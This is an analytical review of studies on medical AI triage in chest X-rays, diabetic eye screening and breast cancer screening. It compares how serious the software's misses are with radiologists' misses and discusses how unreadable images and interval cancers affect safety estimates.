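A third chest radiologist graded every miss, with access to the patient's earlier X-rays but without knowing whether the AI or a colleague had made the mistake. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, defines the grades. A miss was critical if the grader would have phoned the referring doctor immediately, checked whether someone had already acted on the finding, or explicitly asked for follow-up imaging. It was clinically significant if the finding should have led to some action, and insignificant if the finding belonged in the report but required no action.

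| AI's sensitivity | Normal images cleared | Abnormal images cleared by mistake | Critical misses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 47.1% | 12 | 1 to 11 |
| 98% | 52.7% | 24 | 3 to 13 |
| 95.4% | 63.2% | about 57 | 14 |

The ranges follow from the published examples and from the finding that the AI made fewer critical misses than the radiologists at all three strict thresholds. At the 99.9 percent threshold, the AI's one miss was a faint rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman, which the radiologist also missed. At 98 percent, the AI also missed a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, and a catheter that may have entered the wrong vein. It cleared 409 patients at that threshold, nearly 6 percent of whom had an abnormal X-ray.

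In their original reports, the radiologists had missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal images, a sensitivity of 87.2 percent. Plesner and colleagues loosened the AI's threshold until the AI also missed 158. The percentages below are shares of all the abnormal images.

| Grade of miss | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) |
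| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) |

When the AI missed as many abnormal images as the radiologists did, it made almost twice as many critical misses. Only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant. The AI matched the radiologists' 14 critical misses at a sensitivity of 95.4 percent, where it missed about 57 abnormal images in total, compared with their 158. At stricter thresholds it made fewer critical misses than they did. The AI's typical miss was therefore more serious than a radiologist's, but with a strict threshold it missed so few images that it still did less harm.

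Tightening the threshold removed minor misses faster than critical ones. As sensitivity rose from 87.2 to 95.4 percent, total misses fell by almost two-thirds but critical misses fell by only about half, so the critical share rose from 17 to about 25 percent. The counts are small, but the likely reason is that the score measures the software's confidence that some abnormality is present, not how dangerous it would be. An obvious but harmless abnormality can therefore score higher than a faint tumour.

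The grader looked only at missed images, so the study does not show how many of the 1,231 abnormal images were critical. The AI's error rate on critical images could therefore be well above 2.2 percent. The AI was better at catching images with several abnormalities, as the spectrum effect would predict. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports that, at the 99 percent threshold, the AI caught 97.5 percent of images with one abnormal finding and all images with three or more.

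### Does clinical context explain the difference?

Plesner and colleagues think the radiologists' misses were milder because radiologists know something about the patient. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* quotes them as writing that radiologists adjust their thinking "based on clinical context and prior imaging". The AI tools available at the time analyzed only the image.

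Context could help radiologists in two ways. One who reads that the patient has fallen will look harder at the ribs. One who knows that a scar is ten years old may see it but decide not to mention it, which the study would count as a miss. If many of the 100 insignificant misses were deliberate omissions, the radiologists recognised more than 87.2 percent of the abnormal images. In that case, matching the AI to that figure gave it too loose a threshold, which would exaggerate its critical misses. The grader's access to earlier X-rays may also have favoured the radiologists, since the AI could not tell a new shadow from an old one.

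A study of CT scans gives a partial check, because its radiologists had no clinical information either. Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service for the Simultaneous Assessment*, tested a service from the Russian company IRA Labs, where some of the researchers work. The service and four radiologists each looked for 16 kinds of abnormality on 229 scans of the chest and abdomen, 3,664 yes-or-no decisions in all. The service got 423 of them wrong, or 11.5 percent. The study classed an error as minor if it would not change the patient's care, intermediate if it would lead to more tests, and major if it would probably change the treatment or the main diagnosis.

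The paper lists 266 minor errors, 91 intermediate and 20 major. These add up to 377, not the total of 423, and the paper's percentages imply about 134 intermediate and 23 major errors, but on either count about one error in 20 was major. That share is much lower than the Danish result, largely because 262 of the 423 errors were false alarms, while all 20 of the listed major errors were misses. Major errors made up 12 percent of the AI's 161 misses, not far below the 17 percent of misses that were critical in Denmark, though the two grading scales differ.

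The radiologists' errors were also mostly minor and seldom major. Each radiologist missed between 470 and 562 of the 1,328 abnormalities, about three times as many as the AI, but raised at most 27 false alarms. Overall AUROC was 0.88 for the AI and between 0.78 and 0.81 for the radiologists. The AI's lead came largely from findings that depend on measurement or are easy to leave out of a report, such as a widened pulmonary artery, low bone density or a broken rib. On several findings that can indicate cancer, it did worse than all four radiologists:

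| Finding | AI's AUROC | Radiologists' AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Liver masses | 0.79 | 0.85–0.97 |
| Kidney masses | 0.78 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Enlarged lymph nodes in the chest | 0.85 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Widened or bulging aorta | 0.95 | 0.55–0.68 |
| Rib fractures | 0.90 | 0.54–0.57 |

Eight of the AI's 20 major errors were missed liver masses. The radiologists were better at finding masses, and clinical context cannot explain why, because they knew nothing about these patients. They may have learned to look hardest for the abnormalities that matter most. But the AI was far better at detecting a bulging aorta, which can burst, so danger does not fully explain the pattern. The AI also did better on the more serious masses than on masses in general, with an AUROC of 0.87 for clinically significant liver masses. Many of its minor errors were missed cysts less than 5 mm across.

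The severity grades also have limits. Unlike the Danish grader, the experts who assigned them had access to tables of what each reader had reported. In one scan, the AI labelled a blood clot in an artery of the lung as enlarged lymph nodes. Such a clot can kill, but it was not one of the 16 findings, so the mistake counted as a false alarm of intermediate severity. Nechaev and colleagues point out that the false label might still lead a radiologist to notice the clot.

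### Results from screening and routine practice

The largest trial of autonomous sorting in everyday conditions took place in Moscow between May and September 2024. Three AI products sorted 575,549 chest X-rays from preventive check-ups and judged 54.8 percent of them normal. In *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025) analysed the 411 misses, meaning abnormal X-rays that the products judged normal. They classed 290 as clinically significant, including 188 cases of infiltration or consolidation (cloudy areas that can mean pneumonia or tuberculosis) and 78 small shadows that can be tumours. None was a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Most of the other 121 were healed fractures and calcium deposits.

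The Moscow figures suggest that context would help, at least for some diseases. Bazhin and colleagues found useful information in the records or earlier images of 198 of the 290 patients with significant misses, but of only 6 of the 121 others. In 161 of those 198 cases, the patient had symptoms of a respiratory infection and a doctor had heard crackles in the lungs. Such patients needed a diagnostic X-ray and should not have been in the automated stream. Of the 78 patients with small shadows, only 16 had a relevant history or earlier image, so context would have helped much less in catching possible cancers. Bazhin and colleagues studied only misses, so their figures do not show how many correctly cleared patients had similar symptoms.

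Significant misses made up 0.05 percent of all the X-rays in the trial, or 0.09 percent of those the software cleared. Both rates are low partly because most people at a check-up are healthy. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies, including the Moscow trial, which some of the reviewers had run. They put the trial's sensitivity at 99.9 percent by counting as truly abnormal all 260,058 X-rays that the software did not clear. That would mean 45 percent of the people screened had an abnormality, although the review gives the usual range at check-ups as 1 to 20 percent. If 1 percent of the people screened had a significant abnormality, the software missed about one in 20 of those cases. If 20 percent did, it missed about one in 400.

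Two other large studies in the review had almost the same error rate among cleared X-rays but very different sensitivities. At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, 0.08 percent of the X-rays the software cleared were abnormal, and it caught 96.2 percent of abnormal X-rays. In a study of just over a million X-rays in India, 0.10 percent of cleared images were abnormal, but the software cleared nearly everyone and missed a third of the abnormal cases (1,011 of 3,033). *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) gives a smaller example from an emergency department, where only four of 346 patients had a pneumothorax. An AI missed one of the four, yet 99.7 percent of the patients it cleared did not have the condition.

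The share of misses that counts as serious also varies widely. It was 71 percent in Moscow but under 4 percent in a British evaluation of ChestLink, a product of the Lithuanian company Oxipit. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports that ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays, including 426 on which clinicians had reported an abnormality, but only 15 of those 426 disagreements were clinically significant. Some of the contrast may come from different products and patients, and some from different rules about what counts as an abnormality and which abnormalities matter. The Moscow researchers, for instance, assigned each kind of finding to one of the two grades in advance, regardless of the patient's condition. The severity of a system's misses is therefore best judged against radiologists' misses on the same images, graded in the same way, as was done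 in the Danish study.

A radiologist would not have caught every critical miss. An earlier Danish study of ChestLink found one critical miss, a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain. The original radiology report had also called that image normal, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023). Radiologists also miss abnormalities that software can find. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues used another Oxipit product to check 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported (*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, 2024). The check found 35 confirmed misses that mattered, 25 of them lung nodules or masses. That is a minimum, because the study could find only misses that the software had flagged.

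ChestLink has European approval for autonomous use, and a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses it for check-ups on employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Autonomous reporting was still illegal in the United Kingdom in April 2026, because a human had to sign off every report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, support introducing it cautiously there but note that a correct "normal" report can still mislead. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. They also warn that radiologists who no longer see normal images may become worse at recognising them.

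Once radiologists stop reading the cleared images, a hospital loses its usual way of finding mistakes. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of these images, since staff rarely report incidents involving medical devices. The sample would have to be large, because at the Moscow rate 1,000 cleared X-rays would contain about one significant miss on average, with a 40 percent chance of none.

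## Automated screening for diabetic eye disease

In the Danish chest X-ray study, the AI's misses were more often critical than the radiologists'. Software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease mostly shows the opposite pattern, missing many mild cases and few severe ones. But how safe it looks depends on how researchers count patients whose photographs it could not read.

In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The disease causes no symptoms early on, so screening programmes regularly photograph the retinas of everyone with diabetes. A trained grader or software then decides who needs to see an eye specialist.

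### Why severe disease is easier to see

The international scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. In mild disease the only signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls that look like red dots. Moderate and severe disease bring bleeding, fatty deposits called exudates, and misshapen veins. In proliferative disease the oxygen-starved retina grows fragile new vessels that can bleed into the eye or pull the retina loose. Programmes that use this scale usually refer patients from the moderate grade upward, and doctors call disease at those grades "referable".

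The stakes rise with the severity of the disease. Half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Laser treatment or injections greatly reduce that risk. A patient with mild disease mainly needs better control of blood sugar and blood pressure, and the next screening is another chance to catch any progression.

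The camera records the same damage that threatens sight, so more dangerous cases tend to be easier to see. A mild case may give the software only one faint dot to find, while a severe case has dozens of lesions. Human graders also find mild cases harder, missing about 11 percent of them but only 2 to 4 percent of referable ones, according to figures cited in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025).

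Damage to the macula, the small central area of the retina used for reading and recognising faces, is an exception. The macula can swell (macular oedema) while the rest of the retina shows only mild disease. An ordinary photograph doesn't show the swelling directly, so graders look for exudates near the macula.

### Misses by grade

The clearest example of errors falling on mild cases comes from a hospital in Lodi, in northern Italy. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026) tested DAIRET, a program that labels each patient "suspected" or "not suspected", on photographs of 1,051 patients. An ophthalmologist graded the same photographs without seeing the program's output.

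| Ophthalmologist's grade | Patients | DAIRET: suspected | DAIRET: not suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 866 | 161 | 705 |
| Mild | 160 | 85 | 75 |
| Moderate | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Severe or proliferative | 0 | – | – |

DAIRET's accuracy at detecting any retinopathy was only 77.5 percent. However, its 236 errors consisted of 161 false alarms and 75 missed mild cases. If the misses had been spread evenly across everyone with the disease, about ten would have been moderate cases, but none were. The aggregate accuracy therefore makes the program look more dangerous than it was. Some of the false alarms were useful, since 35 of those patients had another eye abnormality that might deserve a specialist's attention.

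The study included no severe cases, so it cannot show how DAIRET handles severe disease. The researchers excluded patients with known retinopathy, who were already under specialist care, and did not grade macular oedema. There were only 25 moderate cases, so the true miss rate for that grade could still be as high as 14 percent. Another 33 patients had no complete report from the ophthalmologist, and DAIRET had cleared 15 of them. One referable case among those 15 would lower DAIRET's sensitivity from 100 to 96.2 percent. One ophthalmologist assigned every grade, and graders disagree most about the line between mild and moderate.

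Rudnicka and colleagues filled part of the gap by running eight commercial systems on photographs from 201,438 visits to a screening programme in north-east London. One system was Retmarker, the Portuguese software on which DAIRET is based.

| Final human grade | Visits | Share flagged, range across eight systems | Share flagged by Retmarker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, macula unaffected | 39,668 | 44.1–96.6% | 46.1% |
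| Mild, macula affected | 18,620 | 79.5–98.3% | 79.5% |
| Moderate to severe | 3,881 | 96.7–99.8% | 96.7% |
| Proliferative | 1,978 | 95.8–99.5% | 97.7% |

At these rates, Retmarker missed disease at about 25,400 visits. Only about 170 of those misses (0.7 percent) were in the bottom two rows, although those two grades made up 9 percent of the visits with disease. The English and international grades don't match exactly. According to *Ethnic Variations in the Prevalence of Diabetic Retinopathy in People with Diabetes*, the lowest English grade of disease covers both mild and moderate retinopathy, so some of Retmarker's "mild" misses might have counted as moderate in Lodi.

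Six of the eight systems caught proliferative disease, the most severe grade, slightly less often than moderate-to-severe disease. When the macula was unaffected, they caught between 92.5 and 98.9 percent of proliferative cases. The lower sensitivity may be because the English grade includes proliferative disease that has been treated and is now stable, or because new vessels can grow near the edge of the retina, outside the photograph. Even so, the systems did at least as well on these grades as the human graders who normally read the photographs first. Those graders recognised 95.8 percent of proliferative cases as needing referral.

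Most of the missed referable disease was in the macula. Retmarker missed macular disease at about 3,800 visits where the retinopathy was otherwise mild. But few of the misses were urgent. Among 18,887 visits by patients with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that led to an urgent referral to an eye hospital for retinopathy. When Rudnicka and colleagues used a simple eyesight test to flag everyone whose vision was 6/12 or worse, about half as sharp as normal, the lowest sensitivity for mild disease with an affected macula rose from 79.5 to 83.6 percent.

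Google's screening system, ARDA, had similar strengths and weaknesses in India, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients, using one photograph from each. They kept only photographs on which three ophthalmologists could agree, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

| Grade | Ophthalmologists | ARDA |
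|---|---|---|
| Could not be graded | 596 | 947 |
| None | 3,258 | 2,652 |
| Mild | 126 | 264 |
| Moderate | 411 | 417 |
| Severe | 37 | 123 |
| Proliferative | 109 | 134 |

ARDA tended to over-grade. It graded 257 patients as severe or proliferative, compared with the ophthalmologists' 146, and only about half of those labels were right. It under-graded four of the 146 as moderate, but the programme refers moderate cases too, so every patient with severe or proliferative disease got a referral. With only 146 cases, the true miss rate could still be about 2 percent. When Brant and colleagues also counted macular oedema, ARDA failed to refer 3.7 percent of patients with sight-threatening disease, about 15 people, and all of those misses were cases of macular oedema.

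Some products perform worse. Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, tested 21 programs on 156 Finnish patients. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 13.3 to 96.7 percent. The typical miss was a moderate case, the mildest referable grade, but moderate cases also made up 66 of the 108 referable eyes. A program that catches 13 percent of referable disease is unsafe even if most of its misses are moderate.

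### Patients without a usable result

A study can report high sensitivity by leaving out the patients for whom the software gave no answer, which are called abstentions in selective prediction. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, measured this effect at a German diabetes centre. They tested two products on 1,716 patients, all of whom also had an eye examination with dilated pupils. One was IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first autonomous system for this disease approved by the American regulator. The other was RetCAD, from the Dutch company Thirona, which ran its analyses for the study free of charge.

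IDx-DR needs four photographs, two of each eye. Staff could not take any photograph of 98 patients and got an incomplete set from another 35. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 438 more as too poor to analyse. It gave a result for the other 1,145 patients, 66.7 percent of the total. Its sensitivity for severe disease was 93.58 percent among patients with a result and 54.48 percent among all patients.

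Both percentages describe the same 73 patients. The examination found severe disease, a category that here includes proliferative disease, in 134 people. The published percentages imply the following breakdown:

| IDx-DR's result for patients with severe disease | Patients |
|---|---|
| Severe | 73 |
| Moderate | 3 |
| None or mild | 2 |
| No result | 56 |

Dividing 73 by the 78 patients with a result gives the higher figure, and dividing it by all 134 gives the lower one. Neither is the share of patients who would reach a specialist, because a "moderate" result also leads to a referral. That share depends on what the clinic does with the last group. If $u$ is the share of severe cases without a result, and $m$ is the share of the remaining severe cases that the software wrongly clears, then

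$$\text{missed} = \begin{cases}(1-u)\,m & \text{if the clinic refers everyone without a result}\\ (1-u)\,m + u & \text{if it sends them home.}\end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is 42 percent and $m$ is 2.6 percent. Referring everyone without a result leaves 2 of the 134 patients undetected, or 1.5 percent. Sending them home instead leaves 58 undetected, or 43 percent, even though the software and its answers are the same.

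The same calculation works for RetCAD and for an ophthalmologist who read the photographs without examining the patient. RetCAD gives each eye a score from 0 to 5 and accepts nearly any photograph.

| Reader | Patients referred, including all without a result | Severe cases missed | Severe cases missed if patients without a result go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetCAD, standard threshold | 369 | 13 | 42 |
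| RetCAD, referral above a score of 0.1 | 766 | 2 | 31 |
| IDx-DR | 900 | 2 | 58 |
| Ophthalmologist, photographs only | 656 | 4 | 55 |

IDx-DR is safe but creates a lot of work, because it refers more than half of all patients. Of its 900 referrals, 571 are people for whom it gave no result. RetCAD's standard threshold saves far more work but misses more cases of severe disease. At the lower threshold, RetCAD is as safe as IDx-DR and refers fewer patients, but Poschkamp and colleagues chose that threshold using these same patients, so it may do less well with others.

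Among patients with a result, both products still did better on severe disease than on moderate. IDx-DR wrongly cleared about 3 percent of severe cases and 15 percent of moderate ones. At its standard threshold, RetCAD wrongly cleared 12 percent of severe cases and 41 percent of moderate ones. Severe disease was easier to detect only if the photograph was readable.

### Are unreadable eyes sicker?

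Photographs usually fail because too little light gets into or out of the eye, as when the pupil is small or a cataract clouds the lens. Blood in the eye from proliferative disease can also hide the retina. Age strongly predicts failure. In India, ARDA could not grade 32.5 percent of patients over 60, compared with 14.9 percent of younger ones, and *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016* describes a strong link between age and poor photographs whether or not staff dilate the pupils. Dilation does help. IDx-DR rejected a quarter of patients' photographs at the German clinic, which did not dilate pupils, while human graders in the London programme, which does, found fewer than 3 percent of visits ungradable.

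At the German centre, patients with more severe disease were harder to photograph. IDx-DR gave no result for 31 percent of patients with no or mild disease and 42 percent of those with severe disease. Staff could not take any photograph for 3.7 percent of patients with no or mild disease, 9.5 percent of those with moderate disease and 21.6 percent of those with severe disease.

In two other programmes, the link between ungradable photographs and eye disease was weaker or absent. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of American Indian and Alaska Native patients, followed up 799 people with ungradable photographs who had a full eye examination within a year. Of these, 0.6 percent had severe disease, 2.6 percent proliferative disease and 2.9 percent macular oedema, rates the study reported as not substantially higher than among other patients. But another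 24 percent had a diagnosis of retinopathy with no grade, and the sample left out anyone who never went for the examination. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* included 3,567 people whose photographs were ungradable at their first screening. At their next screening, 61.6 percent had no retinopathy, 10.0 percent had some, and 28.4 percent still had ungradable photographs.

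The difference probably comes from the patients. The Scottish group had only recently learned they had diabetes, while the German patients with severe eye disease had had diabetes for 30 years on average. Sending people home without a result would be dangerous even if these failures were unrelated to severity. If severe cases at the German centre had failed to get a result only as often as the mildest ones, IDx-DR would still have given no result for about 42 of the 134 severe cases.

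### Who examines the undecided cases

Well-run programmes follow up patients whose photographs cannot be graded. In England and Scotland, a clinician examines the eye directly with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light. In India, staff dilate the pupils and try again, and the programme refers anyone whose photograph ARDA still cannot grade. The referral rule matters for the clean record there, because the published percentages suggest that ARDA could not grade roughly a dozen of the 146 severe or proliferative cases, and those patients reached a specialist only because of the rule.

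Software can also err by grading photographs that it should mark as ungradable. According to the English study's *Supplementary appendix*, human graders found the photographs from 5,622 visits ungradable. The American product EyeArt flagged 95.9 percent of these visits for a person to check, but MONA, from MONA.health, flagged only 36.2 percent and cleared the rest as free of disease. MONA also had the lowest rate of false alarms among healthy patients, 4.3 percent, which would appeal to a programme that wanted to save work. In the Finnish comparison, 16 of the 21 programs never returned "ungradable". DAIRET can't return it either, but Vassallo and colleagues report that it mostly labelled poor photographs "suspected", which also leads to a referral.

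The evidence from diabetic eye screening therefore supports the claim that errors fall mainly on low-stakes cases when more severe disease gives the software a stronger signal and a person sees every case it cannot decide. A missed mild case is also low-stakes only if the patient comes back for the next screening. Similarly, referral helps only if the patient gets the examination. At the German centre, 75 of the 1,791 people in the study did not, some because they went home from hospital too early and others because they missed the appointment.

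## Cancers missed by AI in breast screening

Most of the eye-screening studies compared software with experts who looked at the same photographs, so they didn't count disease that neither could see. In breast screening, many of the cancers that everyone misses are found later. Women have mammograms, X-rays of the breast, every two years in Norway and every three in the United Kingdom. An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a clear result but before the next appointment, often because the woman has noticed a lump.

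Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening, so they are among the most harmful misses. Radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20 to 30 percent of them on the earlier mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Most of the rest were not mistakes, because they were too faint to see or had not yet developed.

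### The MASAI trial

MASAI, run in Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

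Over the next two years, 82 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000) had an interval cancer. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was a non-inferiority test, designed to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent. It narrowly met that standard but did not establish that AI lowers the rate.

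The figures for aggressive cancers look better. Luminal A cancers are sensitive to hormones, usually grow slowly and have the best outlook. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of other, more aggressive types, 27 percent fewer than the 59 in the control group. The remaining interval cancers numbered 39 in the AI group and 34 in the control group, so the whole reduction was in the aggressive types. Gommers and colleagues give these counts without a statistical test. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 percent range from about half as many aggressive interval cancers in the AI group to 8 percent more.

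Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial cannot show what the software would miss on its own. It is also not yet known how many of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group were visible at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team was reviewing them to find out.

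### What AI would miss on its own

Software could clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, as some products already do with normal chest X-rays. Researchers have estimated the effect by running AI on old mammograms from BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, where two radiologists had read every image. By definition, the radiologists found all the screen-detected cancers in these records and none of the interval cancers, so AI can do no better than they did on the first group and no worse on the second.

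Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, tested a product called Vara on just over a million examinations. The 70 percent of examinations with the lowest scores contained 107 of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers (1.8 percent) and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5 percent). If Vara had cleared all those examinations, it would have added only 107 misses, about one for every 6,700 mammograms cleared, because the 625 women with interval cancers had already received a clear result. Counting every interval cancer as a miss, sensitivity would have fallen by 1.4 percentage points, from 76.7 percent.

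Transpara gave similar results on an earlier sample containing 1,254 cancers. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, found that clearing scores of 1 to 5 would have spared radiologists 54 percent of the examinations. Those examinations included 15 of the 949 screen-detected cancers (1.6 percent) and 74 of the 305 interval cancers (24.3 percent). Radiologists had already missed all 74 interval cancers, so clearing those images would only have ruled out a second chance to find them.

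Of the 107 new misses in Hovda and colleagues' study, 12 would have been hard to excuse, because both radiologists had given those cancers a score of at least 3 out of 5 for suspicion. But the 1 percent of examinations that Vara rated most suspicious included 96 interval cancers that neither radiologist had flagged. If radiologists had reconsidered those examinations and found all 96 cancers, the gains would nearly have offset the 107 misses. They would probably have found fewer, because a high score does not prove that the software had located the cancer.

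In a Spanish trial, AITIC, the examinations of 31,301 women went through both standard double reading and an AI strategy in which radiologists never saw those that the Transpara software rated low-risk. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy removed two-thirds of examinations from the radiologists' workload and found 15 percent more cancers, but recalled nearly 15 percent more women for further tests. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the two strategies together found 252 cancers, 54 of them only with AI and 24 only with standard reading. The software had rated 11 of those 24 low-risk, so no radiologist in the AI strategy looked at them.

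Those 11 are 5.6 percent of the 198 cancers that standard reading found, about three times the Norwegian share. Most were subtle. Nine were in tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays from several angles, and two were on standard mammograms, the kind used in the Norwegian studies. If cancers were about as common in both kinds of examination, the share missed on standard mammograms was roughly 2 percent, close to the Norwegian figure. A programme that uses tomosynthesis would need its own evidence before letting software clear images alone.

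### Do aggressive tumours get low scores?

The number of missed cancers does not show how dangerous they were. Pathologists judge the danger partly by the cancer's size, whether it has reached the lymph nodes, and its grade, a rating from 1 to 3 of how abnormal the cells look. Grade 3 cancers usually grow fastest. Triple-negative cancers lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target and tend to be aggressive. Lobular cancers start in the milk-producing glands and often spread in thin strands that are hard to see on a mammogram.

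*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) compared invasive cancers that Transpara gave the top score of 10 with those it scored lower. The study used 99,489 examinations of 74,941 women. Some of these women were probably also in Koch and colleagues' sample, because both studies drew on screening in Stavanger in overlapping years.

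| | Screen-detected, score 10 | Screen-detected, score 1–9 | Interval, score 10 | Interval, score 1–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median size | 14 mm | 13 mm | 19 mm | 24 mm |
| Grade 3 | 23.0% | 20.0% | 32.4% | 45.9% |
| Spread to lymph nodes | 16.5% | 12.3% | 35.5% | 30.8% |
| Triple-negative | 7.4% | 4.9% | 13.2% | 19.8% |
| Lobular | 9.2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 23.0% |

Screen-detected cancers with lower scores were, if anything, slightly less dangerous, but interval cancers with lower scores were more often grade 3 and triple-negative. The groups were small, and no difference in grade, lymph node spread or receptor type was statistically significant.

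The study by Hovda and colleagues included about nine times as many cancers, and the pattern is clearer in its counts. The percentages below cover invasive cancers of known grade or type. "Cleared" means Vara's score was in the lowest 70 percent.

| Type of cancer | Missed by radiologists (interval cancers) | Cleared by AI, among all cancers | Cleared by AI, among cancers radiologists found |
|---|---|---|---|
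| Grade 1 | 13.9% | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Grade 2 | 24.6% | 9.7% | 1.8% |
| Grade 3 | 37.9% | 14.7% | 1.5% |
| Luminal A | 19.4% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Triple-negative | 45.5% | 22.9% | 2.8% |

The software would have cleared grade 3 cancers more than twice as often as grade 1, and triple-negative cancers almost three times as often as luminal A. Radiologists also missed these kinds of cancer disproportionately. The software's percentages are lower partly because it would have left 30 percent of examinations for people to read, whereas radiologists recalled only about 3 percent of women. Among cancers that radiologists could find, the software was no more likely to clear high-grade cancers than lower-grade ones. The slightly higher rate for triple-negative cancers in the last column is based on only seven cases.

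Two British studies also found that AI did no worse than radiologists on dangerous cancers. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* (Oberije, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared AI software with the first radiologist to read each image. The cancers the software found were similar in size, grade and lymph node spread to those the radiologists found. Some of the researchers worked for the software's developer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women and counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months. The system flagged 55 percent of higher-risk cancers, compared with 44 percent for the first reader.

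In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, replacing the second reader with AI lost 40 cancer detections and gained 231. Higher-risk cancers made up 35 of the losses and 215 of the gains. However, the "higher-risk" group includes every invasive cancer, from slow-growing luminal A to triple-negative, so these figures cannot show whether the system was especially likely to miss one aggressive type.

### Triple-negative and lobular cancers

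A small German study suggests that Transpara does have such a weakness. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and the software independently read the mammograms of 15,356 women. If the software gave an image a score of 10, the radiologists discussed it at a meeting even if neither had flagged it. The three readers together found 115 cancers, including 10 that only the software found and 13 that it missed.

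All nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of the slow-growing luminal A type, but four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative. The software caught 8 of the 12 triple-negative cancers in the study, while an average radiologist caught about 10. It did better than the radiologist on luminal A cancers, catching 53 of 59 compared with about 40.

None of the four missed triple-negative cancers was recorded as larger than 20 mm, and none had reached the lymph nodes, although one patient had chemotherapy before her tumour was measured. Early detection is especially valuable for small, aggressive tumours like these. The software gave one of the four a score of 9, just below the cut-off, and gave the others 7, 6 and 2. If it had cleared only examinations with scores of 7 or less, it would still have missed four cancers, three of them triple-negative.

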